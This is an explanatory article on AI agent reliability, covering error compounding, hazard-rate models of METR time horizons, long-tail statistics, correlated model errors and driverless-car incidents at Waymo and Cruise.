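The Princeton finding of slow progress also depends on how the team calculated its overall score, which is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The team left out safety because averaging could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs. That is sensible, but it also excludes the large fall in rule violations from the total. Robustness was also high from the start. Even the least robust agents on the tracker score 0.84 out of 1, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. Consistency and the ability to spot failures are better evidence of a lag than the overall score.

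Rabanser and colleagues also note that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and an AI judge to assess safety. They turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, which they say may have made agents look steadier than they would be in use. None of the models they tested is as recent as Astra or Opus 5.5.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

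Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy as long as models make mistakes, because two models with equal accuracy can fail in different ways. If a model always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its developers can study those failures and its users can work around them. Neither group can do much about a model that fails on a different set of tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate measurement would be unnecessary at 100% accuracy, since a model that always succeeds is consistent and can be certain of every answer without being overconfident. But they note that current models are far from 100% on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models catch up.

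This reply seems right about current models, but the tracker's data partly support the objection. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, so the two qualities tend to rise together, although the most reliable agent ranks only fourth for accuracy. A buyer could reasonably use accuracy to draw up a shortlist, then run each candidate several times on the firm's own tasks.

### How errors add up over a long task

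Even a very dependable agent can struggle with long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a mistake in any of them ruins the result, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete the task 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time, or make about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

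The same arithmetic makes small improvements in reliability very valuable. At 99% per step, an agent has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the agent could now manage tasks ten times as long.

But the steps of a real task are not independent, and a mistake does not always ruin the task. A coding agent that writes a faulty function can run the tests, read the error message and fix the function. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps ruin the task, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Learning to notice and fix mistakes can therefore help as much as making fewer of them.

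Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, for instance when an agent misreads a file early on and bases its later work on the misreading. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make production decisions, found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The first error usually came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. Some of the fall could have another cause, such as harder steps towards the end. These agents also got barely half of their steps right, so the results may not apply to the strongest coding agents.

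Steps within one task also tend to succeed or fail together because they draw on the same skills. METR found that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, six runs would all have succeeded on fewer than 2% of tasks. Many of GPT-5's failures evidently came from the task itself rather than bad luck along the way.

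### The constant-hazard model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's success declines with the length of a task because it has the same chance of failing in each minute, measured by the time a person would need. The chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate, and in Ord's model it is constant. Forethought's web version of the paper suggests this may be because a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt.

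Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. If h is that horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. If h is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, for every agent.

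Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit this prediction. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was about 93 minutes. METR estimated 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks than the model predicts from its success on long ones.

Two other curves can match both figures. A Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study survival times and the failure of machine parts, adds a number called the shape to the constant-hazard model:

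chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. A k of about 0.48 reproduces both of Opus 4.5's horizons.

METR itself uses a logistic curve in the logarithm of time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls with length, and a value of about 0.58 matches the two horizons. For each of three curves that share the 50% horizon, the table shows the longest task that Opus 4.5 could complete at each success rate if that curve were correct.

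| Curve | 99% success | 80% success | 50% success | 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4 min 11 s | 93 min | 4 h 49 min | 16 h |
| Weibull, shape 0.48 | 2.5 s | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 59 h |
| Logistic in log time, slope 0.58 | 6.7 s | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 206 h |

At a 99% success rate, the constant-hazard model gives a task length 100 times that of the Weibull curve. The logistic and Weibull curves agree at 50% and 80% but differ by a factor of nearly three at 99%. The choice of curve would therefore affect any forecast of when agents will be dependable. If horizons at every success rate doubled every four months, the 99% horizon would reach one hour after about 15 months on the constant-hazard model, three years on the logistic curve and three and a half years on the Weibull curve.

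### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

The Weibull and logistic curves match both of Opus 4.5's horizons, but this is not evidence for either curve, because each has two adjustable parameters and can pass through any two such points. METR also took both horizons from a logistic curve fitted to the results, so a logistic curve was bound to reproduce them.

Both horizons are also uncertain. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider ones for models as strong as Opus 4.5, whose true 50% horizon could have been 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR later found a mistake in its calculation that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. This generally lowered 80% horizons and raised strong models' 50% horizons, so Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 was probably too low. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by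 up to 20%.

A few failures on very easy tasks can also shift the whole curve. METR (2026) tested this by counting Claude Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the invented results were strictly better than the real ones. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve could stay high for short tasks and then drop more steeply.

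The same note compares several curves by how well they predict results that METR had held back. A logistic curve with one slope for all models did best, ahead of METR's usual method, which gives each model its own slope. If all models share a slope, they also share the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, and Opus 4.5's unusually low ratio would be mostly noise. That would weaken the case against Ord's model, but the shared ratio could still differ from the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts.

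The time a task takes a human may be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI when the task is short. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range. Improving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is just inside the two-to-30-minute range. If success rates in that range barely change with task length, a small change in the results could move the horizon by many minutes.

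METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate. A model may also have some small chance of failing at any task, however easy. One of the curves that METR tried caps success at 99.5%, partly because research suggests that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. With that cap, an agent would have no 99.9% horizon, because it could not reach that success rate on a task of any length. METR still expects horizons at high success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%, because those two have grown at similar rates.

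### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

Ord changed his mind about the constant hazard in February 2026, after reading an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on. The parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models keep making mistakes throughout.

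In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. With a falling hazard, they do better on very long tasks than his earlier model predicted, and worse on short ones. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. Its low 80% horizon had led him to expect a shape closer to the human one, but Hamilton's fit to the full data gave it a shape similar to other models'. Hamilton also found that the Weibull and logistic curves fitted about equally well, each doing better for seven models. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. This gap is wider than the one in the table, presumably because Hamilton fitted each curve to all the tasks rather than forcing both through the same two points. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as more plausible, but he calls 99% horizons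 "deeply uncertain".

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, questions whether METR's curves can show a falling hazard at all, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half, with a constant hazard on each task. It would complete about 75% of 10-minute tasks, 49% of one-hour tasks and 46% of two-hour tasks. The success rate drops sharply and then levels off because the agent's successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from those with the longer half-life. Anyone who saw only the overall curve might conclude that the agent became less likely to fail as it worked. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

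Zhao shows that repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, four runs of a 15-minute task carry the same risk as one run of an hour-long task, so the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one. If the hazard falls during a task, the horizon should shrink by more than a factor of four, because every run includes the riskier early part. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon shrank by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, which on this model implies that the hazard rises during a task.

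In Zhao's own analysis of the same data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models on METR's original task set, Zhao found signs of a rising hazard in runs from separate batches. This result was weaker on the larger set that METR introduced in January, holding for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test this way. It disappeared for all ten strong models when Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks with measured human times. METR (2026) had such measurements for only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

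Zhao's method also makes the strong assumptions that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks does not change with length. If a server fault spoiled several runs at once, they would agree more often than independent runs would, and the hazard would seem to rise when it didn't. Comparing runs from separate batches guards against much of this problem, but not against faults that persist across batches. The paper is a single-author preprint. AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, although Zhao checked the proofs and results.

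Even if the calculation is right, the result has two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail the longer they work, as the falling accuracy in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* would suggest. Or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent from the start. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because each task has only one length. Zhao proposes giving agents progressively longer portions of the same task, with repeated runs of each, and planting errors along the way to see how often the agents recover.

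## Rare cases and the long tail

Running an agent on the same task many times shows how consistently it handles that task, but not how well it will handle kinds of tasks the test leaves out. Most jobs have a long tail of such tasks, each of them rare.

Most invoices that an AI agent has to pay look alike, and a week of testing will cover them. But a supplier may deduct last year's refund from this month's bill, or bill in two currencies because it merged with another company mid-month. A clerk may see each of these cases only once in several years, but still see something unusual every week. A hospital delivery robot has the same problem. It can handle corridors, lifts and people, but it may also encounter a warning sign lying flat on a wet floor, or a child who wants to ride on it.

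Rare cases can make an agent fail consistently rather than at random. An agent that doesn't understand deducted refunds, for example, will get them wrong every time. If an agent misreads an ordinary invoice but gets it right on a second attempt, it is inconsistent from run to run, which repeated testing exposes.

Distribution shift, in which the world changes after the test, is a different problem from rare cases. If a new tax rule alters half of all invoices in January, the agent may fail on cases that are now very common, even though the test matched the firm's work at the time. People can also cause a shift by reacting to the machine, as some did by putting traffic cones on driverless cars. A firm can deal with a shift by testing again, but a second test of the same size will miss most of the long tail, just as the first did.

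### Estimating the chance of something new

Nobody can list the kinds of case that a test missed, but it is possible to estimate how often they will turn up. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ cases seen

If a firm has processed 10,000 invoices and 150 kinds have appeared only once, the chance that the next invoice will be of a new kind is about 1.5%. An invoice picked at random from the 10,000, if it had arrived last, would have been new only if it was the only one of its kind. The chance of picking such an invoice is 150 in 10,000, and the next invoice should be about as likely to be new.

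The Good–Turing estimate works better for some jobs than for others. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, give a new proof that no method can make the error small relative to the true share for every possible pattern of frequencies. The Good–Turing estimate does so when the tail is heavy, and Ayed and colleagues show that hardly any improvement on its accuracy is possible there. It can fail when frequencies drop very quickly from one kind to the next, because even a very large sample then contains only a handful of one-offs and the estimate depends on luck. The unseen share in such a job is tiny anyway, so the failure matters less.

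A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind of case. A firm might find hundreds of one-offs if it sorts invoices by layout, but only five if it sorts them by the accounting rule they need. The right grouping matches what causes the agent's errors, which the firm usually doesn't know in advance. The method also assumes that the mix of cases stays the same, so it can't predict a change like the new tax rule.

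### Why more data helps slowly

How fast the unseen share shrinks depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose we number the kinds of case from most common to rarest, and the probability of kind k is proportional to k^(−a), where a is greater than 1. This is a power law, and a smaller a means a heavier tail.

After n cases, we have probably met most of the kinds whose probability is above 1/n, which are the first n^(1/a) or so. The total probability of all kinds beyond number K is roughly proportional to K^(1−a). Putting n^(1/a) in place of K gives:

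unseen share ≈ constant × n^(−(1 − 1/a))

Hutter (2021) derives the same result more carefully in *Learning Curve Theory*. If a is 2, the exponent is −1/2, and cutting the unseen share tenfold takes 100 times as much data. If a is 1.25, the exponent is −1/5, and the same cut takes 100,000 times as much. The table shows what this means for a job with infinitely many kinds of case.

| Cases seen | Unseen share if a = 2 | Unseen share if a = 1.25 |
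|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 17% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 6.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.002% | 1.7% |

A firm could reasonably hope to solve the problem by collecting more cases if the tail were the lighter one, but with the heavier tail, about one new case in 58 would still be unlike any seen before, even after a billion cases.

Word frequencies do have a tail this heavy. Hutter counted the first 20,469 words of a book and found that more than half of the different words appeared only once. But a job such as processing invoices may have a fairly short list of possible cases. If there were only 500 kinds, all equally common, the unseen share would fall exponentially, to about 0.005% after 5,000 cases. A claim that a particular job has a long tail should therefore be backed by a count, or at least by evidence that new kinds of case keep appearing.

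### A new case need not be a failure

The learner in Hutter's calculation only memorises, so it gives the right answer for any kind of case it has met and fails on all others. Hutter calls this "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, because a useful AI system generalises, applying what it learned from old cases to new ones. The main reply to the argument from the long tail is that useful AI systems generalise in this way.

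This changes the calculation a great deal:

failures on new cases = unseen share × chance of failing on a new case

If 17% of cases are new and the agent handles nine in ten of them correctly, new cases cause it to fail on only 1.7% of all cases. Based on the calculation in the table, a pure memoriser would need 100,000 times as much data to do as well. Counting rare cases is therefore not enough to show how serious the long tail is, because that also depends on how well the agent handles them.

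The optimists' view has some theoretical support. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) object that memorisation "cannot explain how generalisation performance improves". They built artificial data from layers of rules that expand each symbol into smaller parts, a little like a grammar. Some rules were common and others rare, following a power law.

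When a network had to classify whole examples, its error eventually fell at the same rate as the memoriser's. The network could classify combinations it had never seen, but only if it had learned every part, so one rare part it hadn't learned could make it misclassify the whole example. When a network instead had to predict the next token, which is how language models learn from text, the layered structure determined the long-run rate of improvement, and the frequencies of the rare rules affected only the details of the curve.

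That result supports the expectation that broad training will shrink the long tail, but it comes from artificial data in which only one layer had rare rules. The theory also describes average error, which can keep falling while a model still fails on the rarest items. Real agents appear to generalise unevenly, since their success rates fell sharply when researchers added hazards to tasks that the agents could otherwise do.

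### Ruling out a rare failure

Even if an agent generalises well, its owner may want proof. Suppose it processes 300 invoices without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the owner can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. More generally, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

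To show that an agent makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 invoices, the owner needs 30,000 in a row without an error, and somebody has to check them all. If one mistake turns up, the number rises to about 47,000.

The trials also have to be independent, and rare cases make that unlikely. Suppose the 30,000 invoices come from 300 suppliers, and the agent either understands a supplier's layout or doesn't. The owner has then run only 300 independent trials, and can conclude only that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of suppliers' layouts. Strictly, the owner also has to restart the count whenever they switch to a newer model.

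Showing that a system rarely causes deaths takes an enormous amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US policy research organisation, calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers, whose record was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

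That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, since (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² is 96. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods besides test driving to establish safety before the cars went on sale.

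This calculation does not apply to all work, because proving reliability is impractical only when a failure is both very rare and very serious. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test for injuries. For an office task where a 1% error rate is acceptable, 300 trials without an error may be enough.

One alternative is to extrapolate from a small test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how to estimate the chance that each query in the set will produce an unwanted behaviour, and then use the statistics of extreme values to forecast the risk over a far larger number of queries. The forecast can easily be extended to billions of queries, which would be too many to check directly. But it may be wrong if real users send kinds of query that the test set does not contain.

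### Whether each "nine" takes equal work

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that each further nine takes "a constant amount of work". He had thought the technology was nearly ready after a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014.

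This claim is rather optimistic for a long tail, though people usually quote it as a reason for pessimism. Each nine means a tenfold cut in failures. Suppose engineers fix one kind of failure at a time, starting with the most common. If a is 2, the total number of kinds they must have fixed grows tenfold with each new nine. If a is 1.25, it grows 10,000-fold. The work per nine stays constant only if each kind of failure is rarer than the one before by a fixed proportion, or if each improvement is broad enough to remove a fixed share of the remaining failures. If each kind were 10% rarer than the one before, for example, each nine would take about 22 fixes.

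Karpathy's evidence is his own experience at Tesla, where he recalls going through "maybe three nines or two nines" in five years. He doesn't give failure rates or a measure of effort for each stage, and both would be needed to test the claim.

METR's time horizons allow a rough check on how long each extra nine of reliability takes, such as going from 90% to 99%. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months and the success curve keeps its shape, the failure rate on a short task of fixed length falls tenfold about every 13 months on the constant-hazard model, 23 months on the logistic curve that matches Claude Opus 4.5, and 28 months on the Weibull curve. Each nine would then take the same amount of time but not the same amount of work, because developers have also used far more computing power with each generation. METR's published horizons also stop at 80% success, which is below the first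 nine (90%).

Patel doubts that self-driving is a good guide to other work. He suggests that much of the delay came from building basic perception and common sense, such as how to respond when somebody waves a car down the road. Today's models already have much of this, so using one in a new field may be more like taking a finished driverless car to a new city. Karpathy agrees that the models generalise better, but he thinks many gaps remain and points out that software engineering is far broader than driving.

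A firm can also use AI without waiting for another tenfold cut in its error rate by passing unusual cases to people. Karpathy expects call centres to give AI about 80% of the volume and leave the rest to staff. This depends on the AI agent recognising which cases it can't handle, an ability that has improved only unevenly.

### Errors that arrive together

Copies of one AI model have the same blind spots, unlike a group of clerks, so they can all fail at once. Suppose a firm has 1,000 clerks who each handle one invoice a day and independently have a 1% chance of getting it wrong. The firm can expect about ten errors a day, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model do the same work and fail only on one unusual layout, which every supplier happens to use on one day in a hundred. The average is still ten errors a day, but the firm gets 1,000 errors on that day and none on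 the other 99.

Buying models from several companies protects against errors less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

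Part of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since good models will then agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a broader measure that includes this, dividing the cases where both models give the same wrong answer by all cases where at least one is wrong. If two models each miss 100 questions, both miss 20 of the same ones, and give the same wrong answer to 18 of those, they agree on 90% of their shared misses but score only 10% on the broader measure (18 of 180). The broader measure matters more to a firm that uses one model to check another, since a disagreement at least warns the firm that something is wrong.

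Shared errors can make voting less effective, as an example from legal work shows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question, one will often be right by luck. Giving weaker models equal votes probably also lowered the majority's score, but if the errors had been independent, even a fairly mediocre panel should have beaten its best member.

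Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o (now an old model), Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but on different questions, so the comparison is loose. Averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15% when the correlation is 0.77, compared with more than half when it is 0.2.

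Shared errors also make automated checking less useful. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Good human recruiters may also have rejected some of those applicants as a poor fit, so the difference is not necessarily all due to error.

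One advantage of shared blind spots is that a developer who corrects the model corrects every copy at once. When one of 1,000 clerks learns how to treat a deducted refund, the other 999 still have to learn it. But someone has to notice the model's mistake first, and if every copy and every automated checker makes it, there may be no disagreement to draw attention to it.

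## What driverless cars showed about rare cases

Driving is the best-documented test of the long-tail argument. Developers have worked on driverless cars for about 20 years, US regulators require them to report crashes, and failures usually happen in public, where bystanders can film them.

In November 2007, six driverless cars finished the Urban Challenge, a 60-mile race through mock city streets. DARPA, a US military research agency, held it on a disused air force base in California, with other traffic but no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Three carmakers later set dates for commercial driverless services and missed them. General Motors planned to launch one in 2019 and Ford in 2021, and Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road the following year.

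Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. It took until early 2023 to reach a million miles with nobody at the wheel. Over that distance, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind human drivers would normally report to the police.

One rare case led to the end of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran over her. The software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the right response to most minor collisions, but here it made her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented what happened. General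 Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

### The services at the end of 2026

Waymo operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), though the company counts 13 operating areas. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It has more than 4,000 cars, and by the end of June they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver.

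Waymo's service is less evenly spread than the number of cities suggests. California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is roughly 70% of the national total. In September, Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area but only dozens each in Denver and San Antonio (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*).

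By the end of September 2026, Tesla's cars had driven nearly two million miles unsupervised, less than 1% of Waymo's total. Tesla started in Austin in June 2025 with a safety operator in each car and removed the operators there in January 2026. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that the cars operate in small zones and mostly keep to slow roads. In the San Francisco area, people still drive Tesla's taxis because the company lacks the permits to run them without drivers. Tesla has more cars than Waymo on the Texas register of automated vehicles, 1,507 to 1,321 in mid-November, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car may not be carrying passengers.

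Chinese companies reached a similar scale to Waymo's. Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, and its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide each reported more than 1,000 robotaxis by early 2026. These companies publish much less about their crashes than Waymo does. Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. The US company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, at first only by day and in good weather. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

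### Crash rates against human drivers

Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, even when the damage is minor. Waymo compares its own crashes in these reports with police records for human drivers in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police.

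At the human rate of 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, people would have had about 863 injury crashes over the 220.6 million miles that Waymo's cars drove to March 2026. Waymo's cars had about 156, or 82% fewer, regardless of who was at fault. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports figures to June that show the same reduction, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers. The table gives figures to March for some of the main types of injury crash.

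| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| With cyclists | 56 | 9 | −84% |

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes are now front-to-rear, probably because a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

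The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities, but without any correction the reduction would still be about 73%. Another objection is that average human drivers include people in old cars without modern safety features. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly answers this. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises it, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles. Waymo took part in that study and in most of this research, although several of the papers have passed peer review.

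*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types among all companies that report driverless crashes. This comparison can't show how often crashes happen, but its results agree with Waymo's finding that the largest reductions are in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

Hawkins of The Verge reported in March that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Waymo has not been able to adjust it for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers, and Waymo has only just driven that far. The evidence is therefore strong on injuries but still limited on deaths.

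Crash rates also miss most of what goes wrong in rare cases. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine but injures nobody won't appear in the table. Hatlestad (2026), a climate campaigner, writes in the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo reports long stops to California's regulator but has redacted their location and duration from the public version. The public record of rare cases therefore comes mainly from recalls, city documents and videos.

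### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had already designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. But when a car's software has low confidence, it may send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car can go.

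Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped dead with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of an intersection. According to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, Fast Company later examined city records and found that Waymo's cars had stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, that people had to move about 60 of them by hand, and that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

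Remote assistance is cheap because cars rarely need it at the same time. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every four hours, and each request takes a minute to answer, about four assistants are busy on average. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, the company needs 100. In early 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, so it can't have much room for a surge like this.

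To reduce the number of requests, Waymo updated its whole fleet so that cars receive information about power cuts and can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures. The update dealt with one cause of stranded cars, but others remained. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that on July 4, 2026, Waymo cars sat in San Francisco's holiday traffic until their batteries ran out, then blocked the road for hours.

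### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo stopped using freeways and recalled all 3,871 cars in its fleet. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing, which gives two possible faults. Either the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A car with the second fault might detect the cones and still drive between them.

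Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into another closed construction zone, on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo came up behind a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all lanes so a crew can clear the road ahead. The car sped past the stopped traffic and tried to get around the police cars, and several officers had to block its path.

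California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, after new incidents in construction zones on Highway 101. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that these happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections. The company then took its cars off freeways in every state. It says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

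This case shows the limits of correcting every copy of a system at once. One update reached the whole fleet but evidently didn't cover every arrangement of cones and closed lanes. The cars also failed together, as copies of one model tend to do.

### Floods and school buses

Flooding followed a similar course. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It tightened its weather limits and updated the software, but another car then drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). When heavy rain reached San Francisco on November 18, cars instead stopped at or in the water and blocked the street. This may be some progress, since stopping is safer than driving into a flood, but Waymo still had to suspend service for a day. It suspended service again on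 November 23, before the next storms arrived.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Austin's school district counted 19 violations and said at least five happened after Waymo updated the software. Austin's police described the same fault to Fast Company and said cars had also failed to recognise funeral processions.

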